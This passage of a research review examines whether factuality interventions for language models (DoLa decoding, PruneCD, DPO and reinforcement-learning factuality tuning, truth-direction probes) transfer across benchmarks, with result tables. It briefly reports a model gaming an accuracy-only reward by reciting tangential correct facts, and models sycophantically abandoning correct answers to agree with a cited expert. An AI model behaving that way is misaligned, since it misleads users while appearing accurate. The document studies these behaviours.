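| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 | 73 |
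| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 | 75 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 | 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 | 66 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 | 60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 | 71 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 | 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 | 71 |

Only LLaMA-7B, the model on which Chuang and colleagues developed the method, clearly gained on both benchmarks. Pythia gained 15 points on MC2 but lost three on FACTOR, even with settings chosen for FACTOR. Scores for most of the other models barely changed.

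The drop for Qwen 2 7B is doubtful because an appendix to the retest lists the unmodified model's MC2 as 49, not 58, and DoLa slightly improves on that lower baseline. The baseline for Qwen 2 72B is the same in both places, so its 17-point loss on MC2 looks reliable.

The last column comes closest to a test of transfer. No model gained as much as a point on FACTOR with the layers that suited TruthfulQA. LLaMA-7B lost about five points, and four others lost between nine and twelve. For most of these models, DoLa produced no real gain on TruthfulQA that could transfer, so LLaMA-7B is the informative case. DoLa can help it on either benchmark, but the layers that help on one hurt on the other. The test is imperfect because LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA gain depended on α = 0, which Da Silva and colleagues did not try on FACTOR with the upper layers.

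Other researchers have found the same sensitivity. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) selected the upper half of the layers for TriviaQA and the lower half for translation on most measures. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that contrasting layers generally raised FACTOR scores but lowered Gemma-2-2B's.

### Why the contrast often does nothing

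DoLa needs an early layer at which the false answer is already plausible and the true one isn't. Da Silva and colleagues tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answer tokens across each model's layers on TruthfulQA. In many models, both probabilities stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so an early layer offered almost no information about which answer to favour.

They suspected that newer training recipes, which add a second stage on higher-quality text, might cause the pattern. But in OLMo, the one model whose training checkpoints they could examine, the pattern had appeared by 100 billion tokens, long before the second stage. They found no architectural difference that explained it either.

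*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how little the early layers contribute. On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the early-layer distributions that DoLa selected in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and a perfectly even one over this model's 128,256 tokens would have an entropy of 11.76. DoLa selects the layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's, so a layer with a nearly even distribution is a likely choice.

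If the early layer gives all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, the log ratio becomes

$$\log \frac{q_N(x)}{1/V} = \log q_N(x) + \log V$$

The softmax cancels the constant $\log V$, so DoLa returns the last layer's probabilities, except for any tokens it cuts off. Without the softmax, every token's score keeps the constant, so longer answers gain more. A flat early layer would therefore explain why the gains were large under the faulty scoring and disappeared under the corrected scoring. The retest fits this explanation. With the cut-off disabled, MC2 for Llama 3 8B was 48.84 with and without DoLa, and for Mistral it moved from 48.14 to 48.17.

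DoLa's premise fails on some questions. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) describes a prompt about whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both tequila cocktails. The answer marked true leads through almost the whole network, and a false one overtakes it only in the last layers. Because DoLa rewards late gains, it would make that error worse.

### Written answers to trivia questions

Yu and colleagues ran the ranking tests used for steering methods and also scored the short answers models wrote for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

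PruneCD replaces DoLa's early layer with a copy of the model that skips some layers. To choose which layers to skip, the method removes layers one at a time and finds the removals that lower MC1 most on a validation part of TruthfulQA. The copy still runs through to the end, so its probabilities are sharp enough to contrast with those of the full model.

They compared it with ordinary decoding, DoLa and two other methods. One of these, END, comes from *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) and adjusts a token's probability according to how it changes across layers. The other, activation decoding, uses the entropy of activations. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were:

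| Decoding | TruthfulQA, true\*informative | TriviaQA, exact match | Natural Questions, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 67.0 | 37.0 |
| DoLa | 52.6 | 67.3 | 37.3 |
| Activation decoding | 45.4 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| END | 41.4 | 67.1 | 36.9 |
| PruneCD | 79.0 | 67.5 | 37.6 |

PruneCD more than doubled the TruthfulQA score but added only about half a point on each of the other two benchmarks. If Yu and colleagues used the usual 3,610 Natural Questions, the gain on that benchmark is 23 correct answers. On two smaller Llama models, PruneCD added 20 to 22 points on TruthfulQA and at most 1.1 on the others. Yu and colleagues tuned every method's settings separately for each benchmark, so poor settings are unlikely to explain why the gains differ so much between benchmarks.

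Most of PruneCD's improvement on TruthfulQA came from more informative answers. The share of informative answers rose from 42.0% to 85.2%, while the share of truthful ones rose from 88.9% to 92.8%. If informativeness had stayed the same, the combined score would have risen only from 37.3 to 39.0. DoLa's combined score rose 15 points even though its share of truthful answers fell from 88.9% to 79.1%. Neither change gives a model more facts to recall for a trivia quiz.

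Other decoding papers report gains on several benchmarks, few of which test recall. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's scores across the layers and uses it to adjust the final probabilities. It reports improvements of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA, 8.1% on StrategyQA (questions that take several steps of reasoning) and 7.3% on school mathematics. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) samples several answers and favours what they agree on, rather than contrasting layers. Its reported gains are 11.2% on TruthfulQA, 15.4% on writing biographies and 8.5% on LongFact, a test of long answers. Agreement between samples doesn't depend on a particular layer, which may be why this method's gains transfer better from TruthfulQA to other benchmarks.

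Ranade makes the broadest claim, reporting that TRACE, with one fixed setting, improved results in all 45 combinations of 15 models and three factuality benchmarks, with an average gain of 12.3 points on MC1. TRACE tracks each candidate answer's score through all the layers, then decides for each question whether to mix in evidence from other layers, return to an earlier layer or leave the answer unchanged. It divides each answer's score by its number of tokens, which removes the simple bonus for length. These results would be much better evidence than there ever was for DoLa, but they come from a preprint by a single independent researcher, and another team needs to check such consistent gains. TRACE also works only when it has a list of answers to rank.

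## Training a model to be more factual

ITI and DoLa alter how a model generates text without changing its weights. Factuality tuning changes the weights by training the model on its own answers, after a checker has marked which ones contain fewer errors. The training prompts are usually requests for biographies and rarely come from TruthfulQA, so the relevant transfer is from biographies to other kinds of question.

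### From sampled answers to preferred ones

A biography often mixes true and false claims, so long answers need a finer score than true or false. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures the share of a text's individual claims that a source, usually Wikipedia, supports. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model's biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, which says he was born in Paris in 1951 and plays the flute. Paris is right, but Ma was born in 1955 and isn't a professional flutist, so a text with only those three claims would score one third. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and a smaller model trained for fact-checking compares each one with the Wikipedia article. The score ignores what the text leaves out, so a biography that makes only one claim gets 100% if that claim is true.

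To turn this score into training data, Tian and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them, and paired each answer with every other. The higher-scoring answer in each pair became the preferred one and the other the rejected one. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs, and nobody has to label them by hand.

They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises this loss:

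$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log r_w - \log r_l]\big)$$

Here $r_w$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the preferred answer, divided by the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. $r_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss drops to about 0.41 with β = 0.5. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy.

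The loss compares whole answers, so if a rejected biography gets one date wrong and nineteen other claims right, training lowers the probability of all twenty claims.

Tian and colleagues also built pairs without Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a Llama model answered the question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. This measures the model's confidence, which tends to be higher when the model is more accurate.

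### Results on biographies and medical questions

The biography set covered 355 well-known people, 296 for training and 59 for testing. The medical set had six questions on each of 200 conditions, 150 for training and 50 for testing. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per answer for Llama-2-7B. The baseline is the same model trained to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad.

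| Method | Biographies, correct | Biographies, incorrect | Medical, correct | Medical, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| ITI | 18.5 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| DoLa | 13.4 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Factuality tuning, Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Factuality tuning, confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Tuning on the Wikipedia scores raised the share of correct facts from 70% to 90% on biographies and from 64% to 78% on medical questions. The tuned model also gave more correct facts, so the improvement did not come simply from saying less. Human raters also found higher accuracy after tuning the older Llama-1-7B, with increases from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions.

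With ITI, 76% of Llama-2's claims in biographies and 73% of its claims in medical answers were correct. On Llama-1, ITI raised the share of correct claims in biographies but left the medical share at 63%. DoLa had inconsistent effects. On Llama-1, it raised the biography share by 19 points and lowered the medical share by 5, while on Llama-2 the medical share rose and the biography share fell slightly.

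None of this measures transfer, because Tian and colleagues tested on new people and new conditions only within the set they had trained on. They also relearned ITI's directions from FActScore labels on the same tasks, so ITI's scores here don't show how well the direction that Li and colleagues learned from TruthfulQA would work on those tasks.

### Biography training on unlike question sets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained on biographies alone and then changed the task. They built 2,730 preference pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 2,777 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using FActScore and a list of the most popular celebrities. They trained each model with DPO and with four related methods, IPO, KTO, CPO and RSO, and tested the results on four sets:

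- 44 new biographies
- 100 open-ended requests from FAVA, such as one to explain what the company Hypermarcas does
- 986 questions with a false premise (FPQA), such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when his was the 1921 prize
- 946 short factual questions (KUQA), such as which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child

The scores are FActScore for the first two sets and accuracy for the others. The ranges run from the worst of the five methods to the best.

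| Test set | Llama-2, untuned | Llama-2, tuned | Llama-3, untuned | Llama-3, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 | 82.9–89.2 | 86.4 | 82.8–91.9 |
| FAVA | 60.4 | 61.3–64.3 | 69.1 | 68.1–72.3 |
| False premises | 23.0 | 34.5–44.0 | 82.9 | 47.3–85.8 |
| Short questions | 68.1 | 60.9–67.4 | 74.3 | 56.2–74.0 |

The last row is the most relevant to closed-book question answering. Accuracy fell in all ten combinations of model and method, though a few of the drops were under a point, less than the sampling error. Adding more biography pairs lowered Llama-2's accuracy on these questions further.

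Yuan and colleagues conclude that nearly all the methods do poorly outside the training domain. This conclusion fits Llama-3 better than Llama-2, which gained at least 11 points on false premises with every method. Their headline figure for the largest drop, 8.47%, also understates some of the losses. It matches the drop in Llama-3's average across all four sets with RSO, and that average includes a drop of nearly 36 points on false premises.

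They considered two explanations. Training might have changed the model too little on unfamiliar questions (under-alignment), or it might have taught the model irrelevant habits that it carried over to those questions (over-alignment). To tell which, they checked, for each token the tuned model wrote, whether the original model would have ranked it lower given the same preceding text. Such shifted tokens were about a third as common on FAVA as on biographies, so the researchers blamed under-alignment.

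This explains why FAVA scores barely moved, but not the losses. A model that behaves almost as before can't lose 36 points on false-premise questions. The token analysis also covered Llama-2 on FAVA, where scores had risen. On the sets where Llama-3 did badly, harmful habits remain at least as plausible an explanation.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a much more favorable result. Its training data covered three domains: biographies (7,207 people), plots of books and films (2,257 titles) and definitions of medical terms (500 terms). A model wrote ten texts about each subject. The researchers split the texts into claims, removed those a filter marked as false, had another model join the rest back together, and fine-tuned the first model on the result. They did not use pairs of preferred and rejected texts.

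The experiment compared two filters. The first used an outside checker to keep claims that the matching Wikipedia text supported. The second used a probe on the model's own activations to keep claims that the model appeared to represent as true. The table shows results for the second filter when the model was trained on one domain and tested on another. "Supported" is the percentage of claims that the reference text backs, and "claims" is the number of claims per answer, excluding refusals.

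| Trained on | Tested on | Mistral-7B, supported | Mistral-7B, claims | Llama-2-7B, supported | Llama-2-7B, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots | Biographies | 29.6 → 68.6 | 63.1 → 13.7 | 31.6 → 55.2 | 78.1 → 10.9 |
| Medical | Biographies | 29.6 → 56.8 | 63.1 → 9.3 | 31.6 → 49.2 | 78.1 → 9.5 |
| Biographies | Plots | 13.6 → 59.7 | 10.0 → 10.0 | 47.4 → 53.2 | 21.1 → 12.8 |
| Medical | Plots | 13.6 → 54.1 | 10.0 → 10.3 | 47.4 → 46.4 | 21.1 → 9.1 |
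| Biographies | Medical | 34.6 → 53.6 | 66.4 → 23.9 | 33.2 → 49.2 | 68.3 → 28.2 |
| Plots | Medical | 34.6 → 52.0 | 66.4 → 18.8 | 33.2 → 45.2 | 68.3 → 22.9 |

The share of supported claims rose in eleven of the twelve cases, often by 20 percentage points or more. Training within the test domain still produced higher shares, reaching 76.6% for Mistral on biographies.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* and the work of Yuan and colleagues comes from the choice of test. *The Curious Case* tests models on biographies, plots and medical definitions, all of which involve writing a passage about a named thing. The closest match in Yuan and colleagues' work is FAVA, on which nine of their ten tuned models improved, though only by a few points. Their losses were on short questions and false premises, which *The Curious Case* doesn't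 test. On the type of task they share, both papers report gains, but of different sizes.

Shorter answers account for a good part of the gain. After training on plots, Llama-2 went from 78 claims per biography to 11. Multiplying these counts by the share of claims supported gives roughly 25 supported and 53 unsupported claims before training, and 6 and 5 after. The model also declined 45% of the requests, up from none. It made far fewer errors but also left out most of the correct information it had given before. The DPO-tuned Llama-2 of Yuan and colleagues wrote about 30 claims per FAVA answer both before and after training, so shorter answers don't explain its two-point gain.

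Shortening can raise scores by itself. As a control in the 2025 paper, the researchers removed claims at random and trained on what was left. When Mistral was trained and tested on biographies, this raised its score from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half of the gain from the probe filter. The researchers didn't repeat the control across domains, but eleven of the twelve cross-domain scores in the table were higher than the random filter's score within the test domain, even though that filter had the advantage of training on the right subject. Shortening therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the transfer. The clearest case is Mistral trained on biographies and tested on plots, where the number of claims stayed at 10 and the model declined only 2.5% of requests, although its starting score of 13.6% is oddly low.

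The two studies also left different amounts of room for improvement. Untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 82% on biographies of celebrities in one study and 32% in the other, which used thousands of people with Wikipedia pages, many of them obscure. The studies used different checkers too. In the second study, the model invented about two thirds of what it wrote, which left many errors that were easy to remove.

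The source of the training signal seems to matter little. Yuan and colleagues relied on an outside checker. A filter based on the model's own beliefs scored about 2.4 points higher on average than one based on an outside checker, but the outside-checker filter also improved eleven of the twelve cross-domain scores. The belief filter was not fully independent of the outside checker either, because its probes were trained on the checker's labels.

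Preference pairs versus cleaned-up text is harder to rule out, because neither study ran both on the same data.

### Adding single facts to the training

Yuan and colleagues suspected that preferences between whole paragraphs don't show which fact was wrong. Their method, APEFT, adds preference pairs that each cover a single fact. ChatGPT extracts individual claims from the biographies, and the model classifies each claim as true or false several times. Claims that get inconsistent verdicts are ones the model has only partly learned. For these, the correct verdict becomes the preferred answer and the incorrect verdict the rejected one. This gave 2,063 extra pairs per model.

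The reported average improvement over the original tuning is 3.45%, though the listed scores show an average gain of about 4.1 points. Llama-3 gained far more than Llama-2. Its scores on short questions rose with all five methods, and four of the methods now beat the untuned model. On false premises it gained between 10 and 32 points, perhaps because judging whether a claim is true is similar to spotting a false premise. But its FAVA scores fell by 1.5 to 4.5 points with every method.

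APEFT improves modestly on the untuned model. Llama-3 averaged 78.2 over the four sets before tuning and 79.2 with APEFT across the five methods.

In a control experiment, Yuan and colleagues replaced the true-or-false pairs with pairs made from TriviaQA questions about the same celebrities. Accuracy on the separate set of short questions then rose above the untuned model's in all ten combinations, by 2 to 8 points. Both question sets are about famous people, so shared facts may explain some of the gain, but the same biographies had lowered these scores when used alone. Llama-3 still did worse on false premises than before tuning. Training on answers of a given length, short or long, seems to help with answers of that length.

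### Rewarding correct short answers

Reinforcement learning goes further by having the model generate answers during training and rewarding the correct ones. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions without reasoning first, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Their main algorithm, GRPO, samples five answers to a question and compares each reward with the group's average. If one of the five is right, the average is 0.2, so the right answer scores 0.8 above it and the wrong ones 0.2 below. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, whereas GRPO samples new answers from the model as it changes.

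Each column in the next table shows accuracy on one benchmark before and after training on that benchmark's own training questions, so these are source results. PopQA contains many questions about little-known subjects.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
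| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

DPO on the same questions raised scores on Natural Questions by at most 1.5 points. Reinforcement learning also worked on larger models, raising Qwen2.5-72B's Natural Questions score from 34.6% to 49.6%.

Yang and colleagues then trained on one benchmark and tested on another, after removing every test question that asked for a fact in the training set. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose on every pairing of TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. Llama and OLMo improved on almost all of them. Transfer to SimpleQA failed for all three models. The gains on the other benchmarks are the most direct evidence so far that improvements from an intervention can carry over between closed-book question sets, and the removal of shared facts makes this evidence more convincing than most.

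Training added little new knowledge. With 256 attempts at each question, the original models found nearly as many correct answers as the trained ones. Training instead made some rarely given answers the model's first choice. If an answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 attempts before training, the trained model gave it first about half the time. The SimpleQA results fit this account. A model that is right 4% of the time usually samples five wrong answers, and it learns nothing from them because they all get the same reward.

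Some of the measured gain may come from clearer answers rather than better recall. Yang and colleagues compared their grader, another language model, with human annotators on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The grader accepted 45 of the earlier answers and 59 of the later ones, a rise of 14 points. The humans accepted 56 and 64, a rise of 8 points. With samples this small, the difference between the two rises could be chance, but it would be worth grading a larger set by hand.

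In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), training made two small reasoning models more cautious on SimpleQA but no more accurate. The researchers trained the models on TriviaQA and other data, with a reward that also gave a little credit for declining to answer. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, which is harder, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% of questions to 13.0%, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. MiMo-7B's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 51.1% to 14.2%, while its accuracy stayed near 2%.

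### Rewarding long answers

Wang and colleagues also trained on long answers, some of them to open-ended questions they had made from TriviaQA. On 100 FActScore biographies, the share of Qwen3-4B's claims that were correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The shorter biographies therefore contained about six correct claims on average, up from about five. On LongFact, the share rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but the number of correct claims per answer fell from about 20 to 14.

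A reward for accuracy alone invites other shortcuts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited many correct facts about immigration law. To prevent this, they combined three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \, \mathbb{1}(\text{answer beats the reference answer})$$

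$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number that a web search supports. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third adds a bonus if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model. The main version set λ to zero and μ to 0.1. With accuracy as the only reward, the model reached 69.7% accuracy, but a GPT-4o judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding the third term raised the preference rate to 54.4% and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

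Both trained models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first learned from examples to reason before answering, and were then trained with either DPO or reinforcement learning. The 7,000 training prompts were synthetic, modelled on real chatbot conversations and on LongFact questions outside its test set. The table gives the percentage of claims that were supported on six test sets.

| Test set | Untrained | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
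|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| FAVA | 48.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Biography | 25.9 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 | 50.9 | 54.8 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 | 79.7 | 77.1 |

Of the six benchmarks, LongFact is the closest to a source benchmark, and its gain of 19 points is the smallest. The model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 29.0 supported claims per answer, up from 23.5, so it did not improve by writing less. The DPO model matched it on accuracy, but the judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the untrained model's only 38% of the time.

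The DPO column also narrows the possible causes of the earlier disagreement. Chen and colleagues used about 3,700 pairs, not many more than Yuan and colleagues, and gained 22 points on FAVA, while the biography-trained models gained at most 4. So neither DPO nor the number of pairs can explain those models' smaller gains. Varied training prompts are a likely reason, though the added reasoning, the lower starting score and a different checker could each have contributed.

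All six sets ask for long answers, so these gains don't show that the model would do better on Natural Questions. Chen and colleagues also trained and tested with versions of the same claim checker, VeriScore, and didn't have people check the results. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that claim checkers of this kind score what a model writes and not what a full answer should contain. It proposes a reward that lists the information each answer should cover. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) instead extends checking to the reasoning before the answer, rewarding each step that a source such as Wikipedia supports. When Wang and colleagues checked every claim in the reasoning, the model improved on questions about a supplied document but got worse on LongFact, possibly because the checker penalised tentative guesses that the model later corrected.

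## Whether models hold one general truth direction

Li and colleagues' intervention, ITI, moves a model's activations along a direction learned from TruthfulQA. This can help on Natural Questions only if the model's activations on the two question sets share some structure and that structure affects its answers. Researchers check for shared structure by training a probe to separate true from false statements in one dataset and testing it on another. But a probe only reads activations, so researchers have to steer the model along a direction to find out whether that direction affects its answers.

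### A TruthfulQA probe on other datasets

In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on eight other datasets. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a question followed by a true or false answer, recorded the outputs of selected attention heads at the last token, and used the probe to classify the answer from them. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, GPT-4 generated the false answers, as it had for the ITI transfer test.

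The best probe correctly classified 82.3% of unseen TruthfulQA answers but only 54.4% of answers in the other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. That is a drop of almost 28 points, although the paper's introduction lists it as 25. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% accuracy, so the model had usable information that the probe missed.

Liu and colleagues then trained a probe on 41 datasets, including TruthfulQA, that cover 14 kinds of task. The eight test datasets belong to three other kinds of task: short factual questions, news summaries (XSum and CNN/Daily Mail) and choosing a sentence that fits (the last three rows of the table). The table gives the percentage of answers classified correctly. A second probe was trained on all 49 datasets, including other examples from each test dataset.

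| Test dataset | Probe trained on TruthfulQA | Probe trained on 41 datasets | Probe trained on all 49 | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60.4 | 63.9 | 67.3 | 58.4 |
| TriviaQA | 54.7 | 71.4 | 74.5 | 68.7 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 51.3 | 76.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |
| XSum | 58.1 | 64.0 | 90.2 | 67.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 52.3 | 80.7 | 95.9 | 66.0 |
| Story Cloze | 62.3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 53.7 |
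| HellaSwag | 50.0 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 51.9 |
| COPA | 46.5 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 58.5 |
| Average | 54.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 | 63.3 |

Training on varied data closed about 60% of the gap between the TruthfulQA probe and the probe trained on every dataset. The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The probe trained only on TruthfulQA had probably learned something particular to that benchmark, possibly clues in how its answers are worded.

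The TriviaQA and Natural Questions rows slightly overstate how well the broader probe generalizes, because its 41 training datasets included versions of both sets in which GPT-4 had rewritten the short answers as full sentences. But the training data included no such version of CNN/Daily Mail, and accuracy there still rose by 28 points.

On Natural Questions, even the probe trained on all 49 datasets reached only 67.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model may not have stored many of those answers, in which case no direction could separate true answers from false ones well.

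ITI steers along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, so the most relevant result is how well that difference works as a probe. It did worse than the trained classifier, scoring 77.1% on TruthfulQA but 50.7% on the other datasets, including 51.7% on Natural Questions and 50.4% on TriviaQA. At face value, the direction carries almost no information about truth on Natural Questions or TriviaQA. Yet ITI raised the same model's score on Natural Questions in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues.

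The way the probe classifies answers may explain part of this mismatch. Liu and colleagues' probe labels an answer true if its score is above zero. Suppose every answer to a Natural Questions item scores between 2 and 6, and the true answer always scores higher than the false one. The probe would call them all true and be 50% accurate, although it ranks every pair correctly. Steering doesn't use the threshold, so a direction could fail this accuracy test and still steer the model toward true answers. Liu and colleagues left steering to future work, so their results can't show whether the broader direction would have steered better.

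### Separate directions and shared ones

Other researchers have concluded that models represent truth differently for different tasks. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) attribute this view to two 2025 papers, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad and colleagues and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* by Azizian and colleagues. Both papers found that probes trained on one task failed on others and that the truth directions for different tasks were nearly orthogonal (at right angles to each other).

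This would be bad news for transfer. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the truth directions for tasks A and B. A probe for task B scores an activation $h$ by its dot product with $\theta_B$. Steering with A's direction changes that score by

$$\theta_B \cdot (h + \alpha\,\theta_A) - \theta_B \cdot h = \alpha\,(\theta_A \cdot \theta_B)$$

If the two directions are at right angles, their dot product is zero, so steering towards truth on task A would not change the score for task B, at least at the layer where the steering takes place.

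*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying et al.) argues that a model may have a general truth direction even when probes fail to transfer between datasets. A probe learns whatever features separate true from false statements in its training data. These may be a mixture of general and specific features, so the probe can fail on other datasets because training didn't isolate the general ones. The paper proposes that a model contains directions of every degree of generality, from some that work for all kinds of truth to others that work for only one.

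To test this, they built sets of true and false statements of five types:

- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- Empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
- Logical, such as that 99 is less than 100
- Fictional, such as that Peter Pan can fly
- Ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong

Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, and the ethical examples came from an existing dataset. The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024. Ying and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, a shift in the scores between datasets doesn't lower it.

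Probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the others. A probe trained on definitions, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical facts. These results seem to conflict with the near-chance accuracy that Liu and colleagues found, but the tests differ in more than their scoring. The statements of the first four types are simple and widely known, the same model wrote them, and each appeared as the reply to the same request for a fact. Moving from TruthfulQA to a news summary changes the topic, the format and how the false examples arose. Model size is less likely to explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern in Ying and colleagues' tests.

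Probes trained on the five truth types scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing, on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions from MMLU. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favoured a particular option. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's, and compared these lies with cases where the expert agreed with the model's original answer.

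Training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to widen this separation. Probes trained on the non-ethical types reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70B model, which has not had that training, and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8B model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only with stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a probe can fit its training data.

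A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, including sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general truth directions exist, and they are right in the sense that one direction can separate true from false in every domain. But that direction need not correspond to a single feature that the model uses. Suppose that true and false statements of one type differ only along a first dimension, and those of another type only along a second. A probe that adds the two dimensions will separate both types, even though the types have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, but it can't explain why a probe trained only on definitions works on empirical facts, so those two types must share something.

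Ying and colleagues ran erasure experiments that suggest truth types only partly share directions. They removed everything that a linear probe could use to detect one truth type, then retrained probes on the rest. The retrained probes still worked perfectly on their own types, but when tested on other types, they kept working on some and failed completely on others. Ying and colleagues then fitted a simple mathematical model to these results. It gave most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, and less to those shared by all domains or specific to one.

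TruthfulQA was not among the domains, so the experiments don't show how much its misconceptions have in common with ordinary facts. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering vectors derived from sycophancy data weakly affected TruthfulQA scores. If TruthfulQA is closer to sycophancy than to plain factual recall, its direction would probably transfer poorly to trivia, but that would need to be measured.

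### Predicting which probes transfer

The usual way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, this cosine was a mediocre predictor of transfer. It was close to zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs whose probes transferred almost perfectly.

The trouble is that an ordinary cosine counts every dimension equally. The 70B model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can disagree wildly in the remaining thousands of dimensions without ever disagreeing about a statement. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much the activations vary along it:

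$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \, \Sigma \, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \, \Sigma \, w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^\top \, \Sigma \, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions of the two probes, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data. The matrix records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The researchers call the result the Mahalanobis cosine similarity.

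Take an invented case with two dimensions, where $w_A = (1, 3)$ and $w_B = (1, -3)$. The ordinary cosine is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 3 \times (-3)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = -0.8$$

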